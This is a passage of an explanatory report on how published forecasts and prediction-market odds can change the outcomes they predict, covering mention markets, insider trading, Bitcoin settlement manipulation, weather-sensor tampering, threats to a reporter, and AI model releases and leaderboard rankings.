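Suppose a bank's shares are worth $10 if it is healthy, $6 if it has moderate problems and $2 if it is close to failure. The government rescues only banks that are close to failure, and a rescue raises the value of their shares to $6. Investors who foresee the rescue will pay $6 for the shares of a failing bank. A regulator who sees a price of $6 can't tell whether the bank has moderate problems or will collapse without help.

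The regulator therefore needs some independent information, for example from inspecting the bank's accounts. So does a board that may dismiss a bad chief executive, since the shares of a badly run company can rise because investors expect the dismissal. Relying on prices may also lead regulators to gather less information themselves. Bond and colleagues describe models in which regulators sometimes end up knowing less in total than if they had ignored the market.

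Governments also watch markets when deciding whether to defend a currency. Morris and Shin mention a model in which a central bank's decision depends on how heavily speculators are betting against its currency. Once speculators know this, their bets reveal less about the state of the economy, because they also reflect guesses about what the central bank will do.

Public bodies that watch market prices may still not act on published probabilities. Public health agencies, for example, seem not to have used Kalshi's Covid-19 markets. Regulators have long experience of interpreting bank share prices, and may find it harder to justify an unpopular decision with odds from a small betting market than with share prices.

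A contract can make the response to a price automatic. Some banks issue bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble, and one proposed trigger is a fall in its share price below a set level. No official would then have to decide whether to believe the price or what it means. But if the conversion would hurt existing shareholders, investors who expect it may sell their shares, which can push the price below the trigger.

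## What happens when one person decides the outcome and can read the odds?

A person who decides alone can follow or defy a forecast in seconds, whereas a central bank's committee must first agree on an interest rate. Once that person has seen the odds, reach and lead time are both practically 1, so α ≈ *e* and exposure depends only on how far the odds would sway them.

Whether the odds influence the person's decision depends largely on how much effort or risk acting differently would involve. *413 million bets with over $100 million at stake* (Condon, 2026) lists questions about whether US President Donald Trump would send troops into Iran, rename the Strait of Hormuz after himself, or post again praising Allah. All three outcomes depend heavily on him, but the odds are much more likely to influence the post, which takes a minute, than the decision to send troops, which risks lives.

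People can often change the timing of a decision more easily than the decision itself. A minister who has decided to resign probably won't stay for the sake of a bet, but could easily wait from Friday until Monday, which would change the answer to "Will the minister resign this week?" Pardons and product announcements are similar. The outcome of a question about a weighty decision can therefore still be very easy to influence if the deadline is close to the date the person already had in mind.

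### The Coinbase earnings call

On October 30, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held its quarterly earnings call. People had bet on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket about which words would be said during the call. At the end, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been "a little distracted" because he was following the prediction market. He then added the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3" to make sure they came up before the call ended.

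Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the betting market's size at $84,000. According to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*, nearly all of that was on Kalshi and less than $4,000 was on Polymarket. One Kalshi user thanked Armstrong for "the gift at the end of the call".

Armstrong wrote the next morning that it had been fun and unplanned, and that he got the idea when a colleague shared a link to the market in a chat. A Coinbase spokesperson called the remarks lighthearted and said the company bars employees from prediction markets about it. DL News could not establish whether Armstrong or anyone else at Coinbase had placed a bet. But the sums were tiny for the head of a $90 billion company, so amusement is a much more plausible motive than profit.

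Armstrong seems to have reacted more to the list of words than to the odds. He read out five words in a row, and would presumably have done so whether traders gave each one a 5% or a 95% chance. If so, the response slope was about zero, even though publishing the market changed the outcome. An AI forecaster that publishes a probability for each of twenty words also publishes the list itself, and a playful speaker can read it out whatever the probabilities are.

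### Mention markets

The Coinbase bets were an example of a *mention market*, in which people bet on whether someone will say a particular word or phrase in public. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates prediction markets, defines the term more broadly to include bets on whether someone will attend an event or interact with another person (*CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026).

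Mention markets have covered political speeches, earnings calls, television news and sports broadcasts. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026) lists "MVP", "ankle" and "redshirt" among the words people bet sportscasters would say. A source told Reuters that the markets had generated $90 million in trading a month (*Kalshi suspends Trump speech wagers on US regulatory order*, 2026), but it is unclear whether this covers all of Kalshi's mention markets or only those it has since removed.

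To make these bets, some traders spend hours studying how a person speaks, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). This research can produce good forecasts when the speaker doesn't know about the bets, but it is much less useful once the speaker starts reading the odds.

### Four motives

Someone who knows the odds on their own decision may act on them for several reasons, which push the outcome in different directions.

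| Motive | What the person is likely to do | Likely sign of α |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Whatever seems funniest | Either |
| Money | Bet on the less likely outcome and bring it about | Negative |
| Defiance | The opposite of what the forecast suggests | Negative |
| Wish to meet expectations | What the forecast suggests | Positive |

Armstrong is the clearest example of someone acting for amusement. Few decision-makers explain themselves so openly, so the other motives are harder to document. For example, when Karoline Leavitt ended a White House briefing just before the 65-minute mark, observers could see the odds change suddenly but could not tell why she stopped.

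Unlikely outcomes pay more, so a person who can bet on their own decision has a financial reason to choose them. Suppose "yes" costs 10 cents in a market on whether a speaker will say a certain word, and the speaker can buy $1,000 worth of contracts without moving the price. Betting on "yes" and saying the word earns a profit of $9,000. Betting on "no" at 90 cents and avoiding the word earns only $111. If traders trust a published AI forecast of 10%, the forecast helps keep the price low, which increases the profit from proving it wrong.

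Some people bet on outcomes they can influence. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) notes that Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. A candidate who bets on winning has one more reason to campaign hard, though no candidate can win an election alone. A candidate who bets on losing has a reason to give up, and can easily lose the race by doing so.

A person who decides an outcome may want to defy a forecast or meet it even without having bet on it. A politician who reads that he has a 95% chance of resigning by Friday might stay until Monday to prove the forecast wrong. Another might take the same number as a sign that his colleagues have given up on him, and resign. Central bankers who dislike surprising investors have an institutional reason to do what is expected.

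### How insider trading differs

In insider trading on these markets, someone bets on an outcome they know about before the public does. The decision influences the bet, but the reverse need not be true. This differs from cases where the person deciding the outcome acts on the odds, because the odds then influence the decision.

In a well-known case, Gabriel Perez, who operated Trump's teleprompter, allegedly made nearly $100,000 by betting on Trump's speeches (CBS News, *White House teleprompter operator allegedly made nearly $100,000 on Kalshi bets*, 2026). Kalshi noticed suspicious activity on his account and referred the case to federal regulators. He settled with them and lost his job (Hartley, *Kalshi Suspends Betting on Trump’s Remarks*, 2026). The allegation is that Perez profited from advance knowledge of the speeches, not that Trump chose his words because of the odds.

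The same is true of two criminal cases that ABC News describes. Prosecutors accuse a special forces soldier of betting on the US raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and a Google employee of making more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for. The soldier has pleaded not guilty.

Insider trading can make the odds more accurate, because it moves the price towards what the insider knows. It is unfair to other traders, but it doesn't make a forecast more likely to influence the outcome. To distinguish insider trading from a forecast's influence, one can ask whether the decision would have been the same if nobody had published any odds.

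When one person decides the outcome and can read the odds, it is sometimes hard to tell whether the odds influenced the decision. In October, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported that Kalshi was examining a few small bets on Katie Zacharia, who got the job. The bettors may have been lucky or had inside information. It is much less likely that Trump chose a press secretary to suit a few small bets, but we can't rule it out from the trading records alone.

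### A game with no accurate forecast

Suppose a speaker can choose whether to say a certain word tonight and cares only about proving the published forecast wrong. The speaker says the word if the forecast is below 50% and avoids it if the forecast is above 50%, so a forecast of 20%, for example, guarantees that the word is said. If the speaker also always makes the same choice at exactly 50%, such as saying the word, no published forecast can be accurate.

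The forecast can be accurate if the speaker chooses at random. When it gives a 50% chance that the speaker will say the word, saying it and avoiding it are equally surprising, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either. If the speaker then decides by tossing a coin, the chance is 50%, as forecast.

Game theorists call this game *matching pennies*. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. Any predictable habit lets the opponent win, so the best strategy for both players is to choose at random.

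Even with perfect knowledge of the speaker, the forecaster can't beat a forecast of 50% in this game. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the speaker does, and every other forecast scores worse. For example, a forecast of 40% leads the speaker to say the word, which gives a score of 0.36.

Most speakers also care about what they say. Let *p* be the published chance of the word, and suppose that each choice is worth as much to the speaker as the probability the forecast gave to the other choice. Saying the word is then worth 1 − *p* and avoiding it is worth *p*. If the word is also part of a campaign slogan, saying it might be worth an extra 0.4. The speaker will say it whenever

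1 − *p* + 0.4 > *p*

which means whenever *p* is below 70%. The only forecast that can be accurate is now 70%, and only if the speaker says the word with exactly that probability. If the slogan were worth more than 1, the speaker would say the word whatever the forecast, and 100% would be accurate. People with strong reasons for their choice are therefore less exposed to forecasts, however much they enjoy surprising others.

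The forecaster's uncertainty about the speaker's mood can have the same effect as randomizing with a probability of exactly 70%, which a speaker may seem unlikely to do. Suppose the extra value of saying the word is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If the forecast is *p*, the chance that the speaker says the word is then 1 − *p*, so a forecast of 30% leads to a 70% chance, and a forecast of 50% is accurate without any coin toss. The forecaster can't reach 50% by repeated correction, because after publishing 30% it would switch to 70%, then back to 30%, and so on forever.

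### Contrarian or conformist?

A speaker who wants to please the audience says whatever was forecast as likely. A forecast of either 0% or 100% would then be accurate, so the forecaster in effect chooses what the speaker says.

The forecaster often won't know which kind of speaker it is forecasting. In the next table, the speaker is either a contrarian, who always does whatever is less likely according to the forecast, or a conformist, who always does whatever is more likely. Both toss a coin if the forecast is exactly 50%, so a 50% forecast is accurate in every row.

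| Chance that the speaker is a contrarian | Chance of the word after a forecast below 50% | Chance of the word after a forecast above 50% | Other accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% and 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | None |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

If the two types are equally likely, the forecast has no effect on the probability of the word, even though the speaker always reacts to it. A forecaster who slightly misjudges the speaker's character may get the direction of the effect wrong. Past behavior helps only a little, because the same person may enjoy surprising journalists one week and need to reassure investors the next.

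### Big Players

The economists Steve Hanke and Roger Koppl argued in *Big Players ravage prediction markets* (September 2026) that powerful individuals make these markets less accurate. They accept that prices can reveal true probabilities for events that no trader can influence, such as a hurricane reaching Hawaii. But a "Big Player", such as a president or a Federal Reserve official, may be able to both bet on an event and influence it. Other traders then have less reason to study the world and more reason to guess what the Big Player will do.

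Hanke and Koppl support this with the case of two Fed officials who traded extensively in 2020, while the Fed was spending trillions of dollars to stabilize markets. One had invested in funds that owned the same kind of mortgage-backed bonds the Fed was buying. The case shows that senior officials sometimes have a financial interest in their own policies, but it involved ordinary investments and doesn't show that either official changed a policy to make money.

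The argument is more convincing for questions about interest rates than for questions about whether Trump will say a certain word. Predicting Trump's words is entirely a matter of guessing what he will do, so traders who study him aren't neglecting anything more important. But traders who bet on interest rates by watching only the officials may stop collecting useful information about the economy. The column doesn't measure how much accuracy markets lose this way.

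A Big Player can also make the odds less reliable without betting. If traders know that a president reads the odds and likes to defy them, they have to guess how he will react to the price their own trades produce.

### What the platforms and regulators do

Kalshi argues that it can police its own markets. Its head of enforcement told ABC News that the company searches social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. It also checks users' names against the campaign payrolls in federal election filings, because salaried campaign staff are not allowed to trade on election markets. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026.

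Kalshi's chief regulatory officer also defended mention markets in October, saying the company lists those with "true hedging utility", which means businesses can use them to offset a risk. For example, an airline might bet that a president will mention new sanctions, so that the winnings cover some of its losses if he does. According to NPR, a former employee said that one of Kalshi's founders also saw mention markets as a way to attract customers who aren't interested in sports.

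US exchanges can usually launch a market themselves by certifying that it follows the rules, including one against contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". In 2026, the CFTC became much stricter about how this applies to mention markets:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August | During a CFTC review, Kalshi removes mention markets on sports |
| September 22 | CFTC staff tell exchanges to presume that mention markets are open to manipulation |
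| November 13 | The CFTC orders Kalshi to halt markets on what Trump will say |
| January 29, 2027 | New reporting rules take effect |

The September advisory requires stronger evidence from exchanges before they list such a contract (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*). The November order is a pause while the agency considers the contracts further. Kalshi's chief executive complied with the order but opposed it (Washenko, 2026, *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*). The new reporting rules will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to catch people who bet on their own decisions.

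Large gaps remain. Kalshi still planned to offer markets on what Vice President JD Vance will say and which senior officials will leave the administration in 2026. Polymarket's markets on what people will say are available only on its overseas site, which the CFTC doesn't regulate.

Rules about who may trade also address only the motive to profit from bets. Coinbase already barred its staff from betting on the company, but Armstrong could still read out the words without breaking that ban. Removing a market removes both the bets and the odds, but an AI forecaster could still publish a probability for every word in a speech without taking any bets.

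## Which outcomes are settled by a measure that readers can move?

Questions about views, downloads, searches and chart positions are settled by counts that readers can increase themselves. If someone reads a forecast that a song will reach number one and plays it out of curiosity, that play counts toward the song's chart position.

A forecast could change the answer to such a question by changing the thing being measured, as when more people play a song. It could also prompt someone to change the record that settles the question without changing the event itself, for example by tampering with a thermometer on a mild day. Experiments show that information about popularity changes what people choose. There is also good evidence that people interfere with records, but most known cases involve bets on the answer.

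### False popularity that became real

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an experiment in which the researchers secretly reversed the song rankings on their own music website. There, 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

The false rankings also reduced the total number of downloads, perhaps because they led people to songs they didn't enjoy. Such rankings could therefore make "Will this song pass 500 downloads?" more likely to resolve yes and "Will the site pass 20,000 downloads?" less likely.

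Even true popularity figures make success harder to predict. *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* describes an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants, only some of whom could see which songs others had downloaded. The more strongly participants could influence one another, the bigger the hits became and the harder they were to predict. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly determined success.

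A single vote can start this process. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a first vote, up or down, and left others alone for comparison. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to UPI (2013). A false upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because users corrected them. The upvotes changed some people's opinions and led more people to vote. The effect varied by topic.

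If forecasts work similarly, predicting that a post will be a hit should have more effect than predicting that it will flop. But a forecast would probably have less effect than the false figures did. Everyone choosing a song or rating a comment saw those figures at the moment of choice, so reach was practically 1, whereas most people who play a song won't have read a forecast about it. The figures were also presented as what other people had already done, which may be more persuasive than a prediction of what they will do. And the bands were unknown, so listeners had little other information about them.

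A false lead can also fade. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen. Some people ignore the rankings and choose what they think is best, which makes the better option look more popular and gives others a reason to switch to it. This correction can change the answer to a forecasting question only if it comes before the deadline. If a song that deserves tenth place is first when the weekly chart closes, a question about whether it would reach number one that week resolves as yes, even if the song falls later.

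### Small counts and short windows

When an outcome is measured by attention, readers can make a forecast come true without believing it. Someone who thinks it absurd to forecast that an obscure video will be the day's most watched may click on it out of curiosity, and that view counts as much as a fan's. Many people who want to check a forecast about the week's most-searched name will search for that name.

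How much these extra clicks matter depends on the size of the count. Suppose a video would normally get 2,000 views tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 300, and the question is whether it will get more than 2,200. Without a forecast, the chance is 25%. Now suppose a popular website publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in it sends eight more readers to watch. If *p* is the published probability, the chance becomes

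*P* = Φ((2,000 + 800*p* − 2,200) / 300)

where Φ again converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A published forecast of 25% brings 200 extra views, which raises the chance to 50%. If the website corrects its forecast to 50%, the chance rises to 75%, and if it then publishes 75%, the chance rises to 91%. The only accurate forecast is 97%.

The same readers have much less effect on a larger count or over a longer period. In this table, the chance without a forecast is always 25%:

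| Expected views | Standard deviation | Threshold | Only accurate published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in one day | 300 | 2,200 | 97% |
| 60,000 in 30 days | 1,640 | 61,100 | 30% |
| 2 million in one day | 100,000 | 2,067,000 | 25% |

The forecast has less influence on a 30-day question than on a one-day question here because ordinary fluctuations build up over the month, while the forecast brings only one burst of viewers. A long window gives little protection when that burst keeps growing because viewers share what they watch or the site recommends whatever is becoming popular. If each extra viewer leads an average of 0.8 others to watch, as in the earlier example of copying, the total response is five times as large and the accurate forecast for the 30-day question rises from 30% to about 95%.

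Readers of a forecast can change a chart position if there are enough of them to close the gap between neighboring entries. A few hundred plays won't change the position of a song that leads by a million, but they can decide which of two obscure songs comes 40th. A small change can also reorder a benchmark leaderboard when the top scores are close, but only an AI developer can make that change.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

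Some people move a measure on purpose, and the most detailed evidence comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that pay $1 if the price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, each contract settled on the price at a single moment, as calculated by a service called Chainlink from prices on many exchanges. Someone who had bet on "up" could therefore buy Bitcoin just before the close to push the price to at least its starting level. This changes the real market price only briefly, and the change carries no information about what Bitcoin is worth.

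*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looks for such pushes. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could follow about 243,000 accounts through 16,073 windows between February 12 and April 8. They compared these trades with Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch.

After the contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance rose by 50% in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still close to even odds ten seconds before the end, when a small price move is most likely to change the outcome. About a quarter of the final price move in those windows reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other windows. If traders had been reacting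 to news, the price should have stayed where it was.

This betting market could affect Bitcoin's price even though it is much smaller than the market for Bitcoin itself. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. But a manipulator only has to outweigh the trading in the last few seconds, and in half of all windows the price ended less than 0.07% from where it began.

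Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of windows in which the final ten seconds were most lopsided compared with the rest of the same window. They recorded how often the less likely side won when the late trading favored it:

| Market's chance for the favorite | Underdog wins in other windows | Underdog wins after a late push in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
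| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

When traders considered the result at least 90% certain ten seconds before the end, a late push overturned it about a third of the time.

These win rates show that late trading changed the answers, but not why people traded. A large purchase moves the price whatever its purpose. One innocent explanation is hedging, in which traders who have sold "up" contracts buy Bitcoin to protect themselves against a rise. Dai and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt it. A nearly decided contract has very little risk to hedge, yet pushes often overturned such contracts. The buying also came in one burst at the end of the window, even though the sellers' risk had been building throughout.

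The profits are weaker evidence than they look. A group of 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious ones. But Dai and colleagues chose those accounts partly because each had made at least $2,000 in the suspicious windows. Accounts that were just lucky in those windows would also show large profits there and unremarkable results elsewhere.

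### Longer windows and average prices

In the first version of the study, from June, Dai and colleagues proposed longer contracts as the remedy. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same source for Bitcoin's price, but trading at their close rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't bounce back afterwards. Over a longer window, the price usually moves too far from its starting point for a small push to change the outcome.

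In August, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the findings, Polymarket instead began settling the contracts on an average price. From August 14, the five-minute contracts used the average over the last 60 seconds. Raising the price by 0.06% for the final ten seconds now raises their settlement price by only 0.01%.

The November version of the study shows that this worked. Between August 14 and October 31, late pushes no longer helped the underdog. When the favorite had at least a 90% chance, the underdog won 2.5% of the time after a push against the favorite, compared with 2.0% in other windows. Dai and colleagues also identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterwards, those accounts made $8,000 in such windows. Some of that drop would be expected if luck had put accounts on the list, and only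 323 of them were still trading, but luck can't explain why the pushes stopped working. Manipulators showed little sign of adapting by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

The same choice arises for other assets. Kalshi introduced fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August, and CME Group, a futures exchange, already settles its hourly contracts on an average over the last 30 seconds or minute. Anyone writing a question about a price can likewise ask about a daily or weekly average. An average would also reduce the effect of a brief reaction to a published forecast, such as a jump in a small company's shares.

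### A weather station in Paris

Although a forecast can't change the weather, a person can change the thermometer reading that settles a bet on it. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Euronews (2026) reported that on April 6, the reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. One user made almost €30,000 after betting heavily on more than 21°C when the consensus was 18°C. A similar anomaly occurred later that month.

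France's weather agency, Météo-France, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Bets on each of the two days totaled more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month. Police opened an investigation, and Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that Polymarket had switched to a sensor at another airport.

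The agency's complaint makes tampering a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that a bettor was responsible. Moving the bets to another airport doesn't remove the risk if they still depend on one sensor. A question that used the median of several stations would be harder to corrupt, because changing one reading would usually have little effect on the median.

### Threats against a war reporter

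Bettors have also tried to change a record by pressuring the person who wrote it. On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count under the rules, even if their debris caused damage, so the answer could depend on whether a missile or only fragments had landed.

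Fabian (2026) reports that strangers then emailed him to ask for a "correction" saying that Israel had intercepted the missile. Someone circulated a forged reply in which he appeared to agree. Another journalist's acquaintance, who had placed bets, offered that journalist part of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man who said that the report would cost "us" $900,000 then sent Fabian messages that threatened his life and gave details about his family.

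Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The size of the market is less certain, since Fabian puts the bets on March 10 at more than $14 million, while Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* gives $23 million.

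The pressure failed, but Fabian worried that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. A news report is an especially vulnerable resolution source when the question depends on a detail that hardly matters to the story, because the writer has little reason to defend that detail and the bettors have a lot of money at stake.

### Would a forecast be enough without a bet?

Bets motivated the Bitcoin pushes and the threats against Fabian, and probably the tampering with the temperature readings, if there was any. These cases show that a few people with a strong enough motive can move a measure, or at least try to, but not that a published probability would give anyone that motive. The bettors who threatened Fabian needed the answer to be "no" whether the odds were 20% or 80%, so the response slope could have been close to zero even if they had succeeded.

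A forecast without a betting market is most likely to matter to people who already care about the result. For example, fans who want a band to reach number one may play its song repeatedly. They may think this is hopeless if the forecast is 1% and unnecessary if it is 99%, but at 50% they may think a few more hours could decide the result. Close polls raised turnout in Swiss referendums in much the same way. If fans respond like this, raising the forecast from 1% to 50% makes success more likely, but raising it from 50% to 99% makes success less likely.

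A forecast might also influence the person who interprets the record. For example, a volunteer might have to rule on whether falling debris counts as a missile strike when the evidence is ambiguous and a respected AI gave "yes" a 97% chance. The volunteer may assume the AI knew something and rule "yes", without any bet, threat or dishonesty. None of these cases provides evidence of this, but it would be easy to prevent by having someone who hasn't seen the forecast make the ruling.

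## Can forecasts about AI developers, model releases and benchmarks change AI development?

Forecasts could plausibly influence when an AI company releases a model, what it names the model and which version it submits to a leaderboard, but nobody seems to have documented a published forecast doing so. Their influence is clearest inside AI research, where some automated systems already use forecasts to decide which experiments to run.

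Questions about AI are unusually open to influence from forecasts because a few companies decide many of the outcomes and people at those companies follow the odds. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reports that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used inside knowledge to bet, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that the company updated its policy to clearly ban such bets.

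Reach is therefore high and lead time is long, so exposure depends mainly on outcome elasticity. A company can easily move a launch by two days, but making a model good enough to launch may take months of work that no forecast can shorten much.

### Release dates and names

A company has a lot of control over how a question about its own model release resolves. Polymarket's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* could resolve as yes only if OpenAI announced the model and opened it to the general public, rather than just to a closed test. The model also had to be named GPT-6 or be a clear successor to GPT-5. OpenAI could therefore choose the release date, how widely to open access and, to a large extent, whether the name qualified.

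On September 2, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compared two Kalshi markets with October 1 deadlines. Traders gave about a 98.5% chance that OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, by then, and about an 88% chance that it would release any model called "GPT-6 or greater". Any GPT-6 released by then would almost certainly be Astra, so the implied chance that Astra would be called GPT-6 was 88 / 98.5, or about 89%.

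At 11 a.m. that day, traders were offering 19 cents for the GPT-6 contract. By 12:30 p.m. it cost more than 80 cents, although OpenAI had published nothing new. Hari also asked six AI models that had access to the public record but not to prices, and their median estimate of the chance that the model would be named GPT-6 was 39%. OpenAI launched it the next day as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

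The choice of name is much more likely to have influenced the odds than the other way around. Companies usually prepare their launch materials more than a day ahead, so someone who had seen them could have bought the contracts. The buyers may also have guessed right. Similar suspicions arose in December 2025, when four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11 (Drew, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*).

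A forecast could change a model's name more easily than its release date, because the company ships the same model whatever it is called. Astra's release date depended partly on security and safety. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident. It also had to decide whether Astra's hacking abilities had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. On September 1, it announced that they had and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The US government may affect timing too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' concern that unpublished federal rules are giving some companies a head start.

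Published odds are most likely to affect a release when the model is ready and the deadline is days away. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with access for paying ChatGPT users due over the next few days. Polymarket traders had put the chance of a release by that date at 85.5%. If a question with that deadline required general access, OpenAI could have changed the answer by giving subscribers access slightly sooner.

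### How leaderboard questions are settled

Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* resolves according to the rankings on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If the other tie-breaks don't settle a tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

Arena turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model 11 points ahead should win about 52%.

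A company can influence its score by choosing which version of a model to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies could publish the best result and keep the others secret.

Luck alone makes the best of many results look better than it should. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so these tests show that rankings can differ by luck, but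 they don't measure how much a company usually gains by picking its best score.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The study's simulations had suggested gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. Both sides had a stake, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models.

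Companies can also train models to rank higher on the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has only 500 questions and that an AI judges the answers.

Small gains matter because first place can change hands quickly. Google took the lead on November 14, 2024, OpenAI on November 20, and Google again on November 21, so a question about which company was first would have had different answers on November 20 and 21.

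Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, a model tested before its release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after the release. A company that lists a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The new votes should correct most of the luck in the early score, but companies may still test several versions privately and release the best. A question that resolves within days of a launch could depend on a preliminary score unless its rules exclude such scores.

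Companies wanted first place on Arena before anyone bet on it, so the odds probably give them little extra motivation except in a close contest. Arena can list a model up to two weeks before its general release if the company publicly commits to releasing it. In early December, a company with 45% odds of finishing the year in first place might use this rule to enter a nearly finished model. It would have less reason to hurry if its odds were 2% or 98%.

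### Trend lines, money and computing power

There is little evidence that forecasts of AI progress have become targets. Singh and colleagues argue that benchmarks heavily influence research and funding, but a company can try to get a high score without having seen a forecast of it. The chip industry provides a better precedent. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers later based shared plans for new technology on that trend. The forecast was probably partly self-fulfilling, though nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved without it.

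Forecasts could also speed up AI development by attracting investment. Astral Codex Ten predicts that businesses and investors will ask AI forecasters how much money a new project will make. An optimistic answer could attract funding for more computing power, which would make the predicted advance happen sooner. Plans for data centers change much more slowly than share prices, which the Citrini essay may have moved within a day.

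A forecast that attracts extra investment in AI might bring a benchmark record forward only slightly. Suppose the computing power used to train the best models doubles every six months, and the record requires a fixed amount of it. If the forecast leads investors to pay for 10% more computing power, the record comes about 25 days sooner. If the record was expected exactly at the question's deadline, with a standard deviation of six months, the chance that the question resolves yes rises from 50% to about 55%. The effect would be smaller if chips or electricity were scarce, because the money would buy less computing power. It could be close to zero if the record depended on an idea nobody had thought of yet.

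### If every company expects the others to speed up

A forecast about rivals can by itself change a company's plans. Arun gives a hypothetical example in *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research about training models to predict their own later forecasts. Several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing models over the next six months. It predicts that competition will lead most of them to speed up. Each company concludes that slowing down alone would reduce its influence without making anyone safer. So they all speed up, and the forecast is accurate mainly because they read it.

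This can happen only if the companies would have stayed cautious had they expected the others to do so. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a company values each outcome according to what it and its one rival do:

| | Rival stays cautious | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Company speeds up | 3 | 2 |

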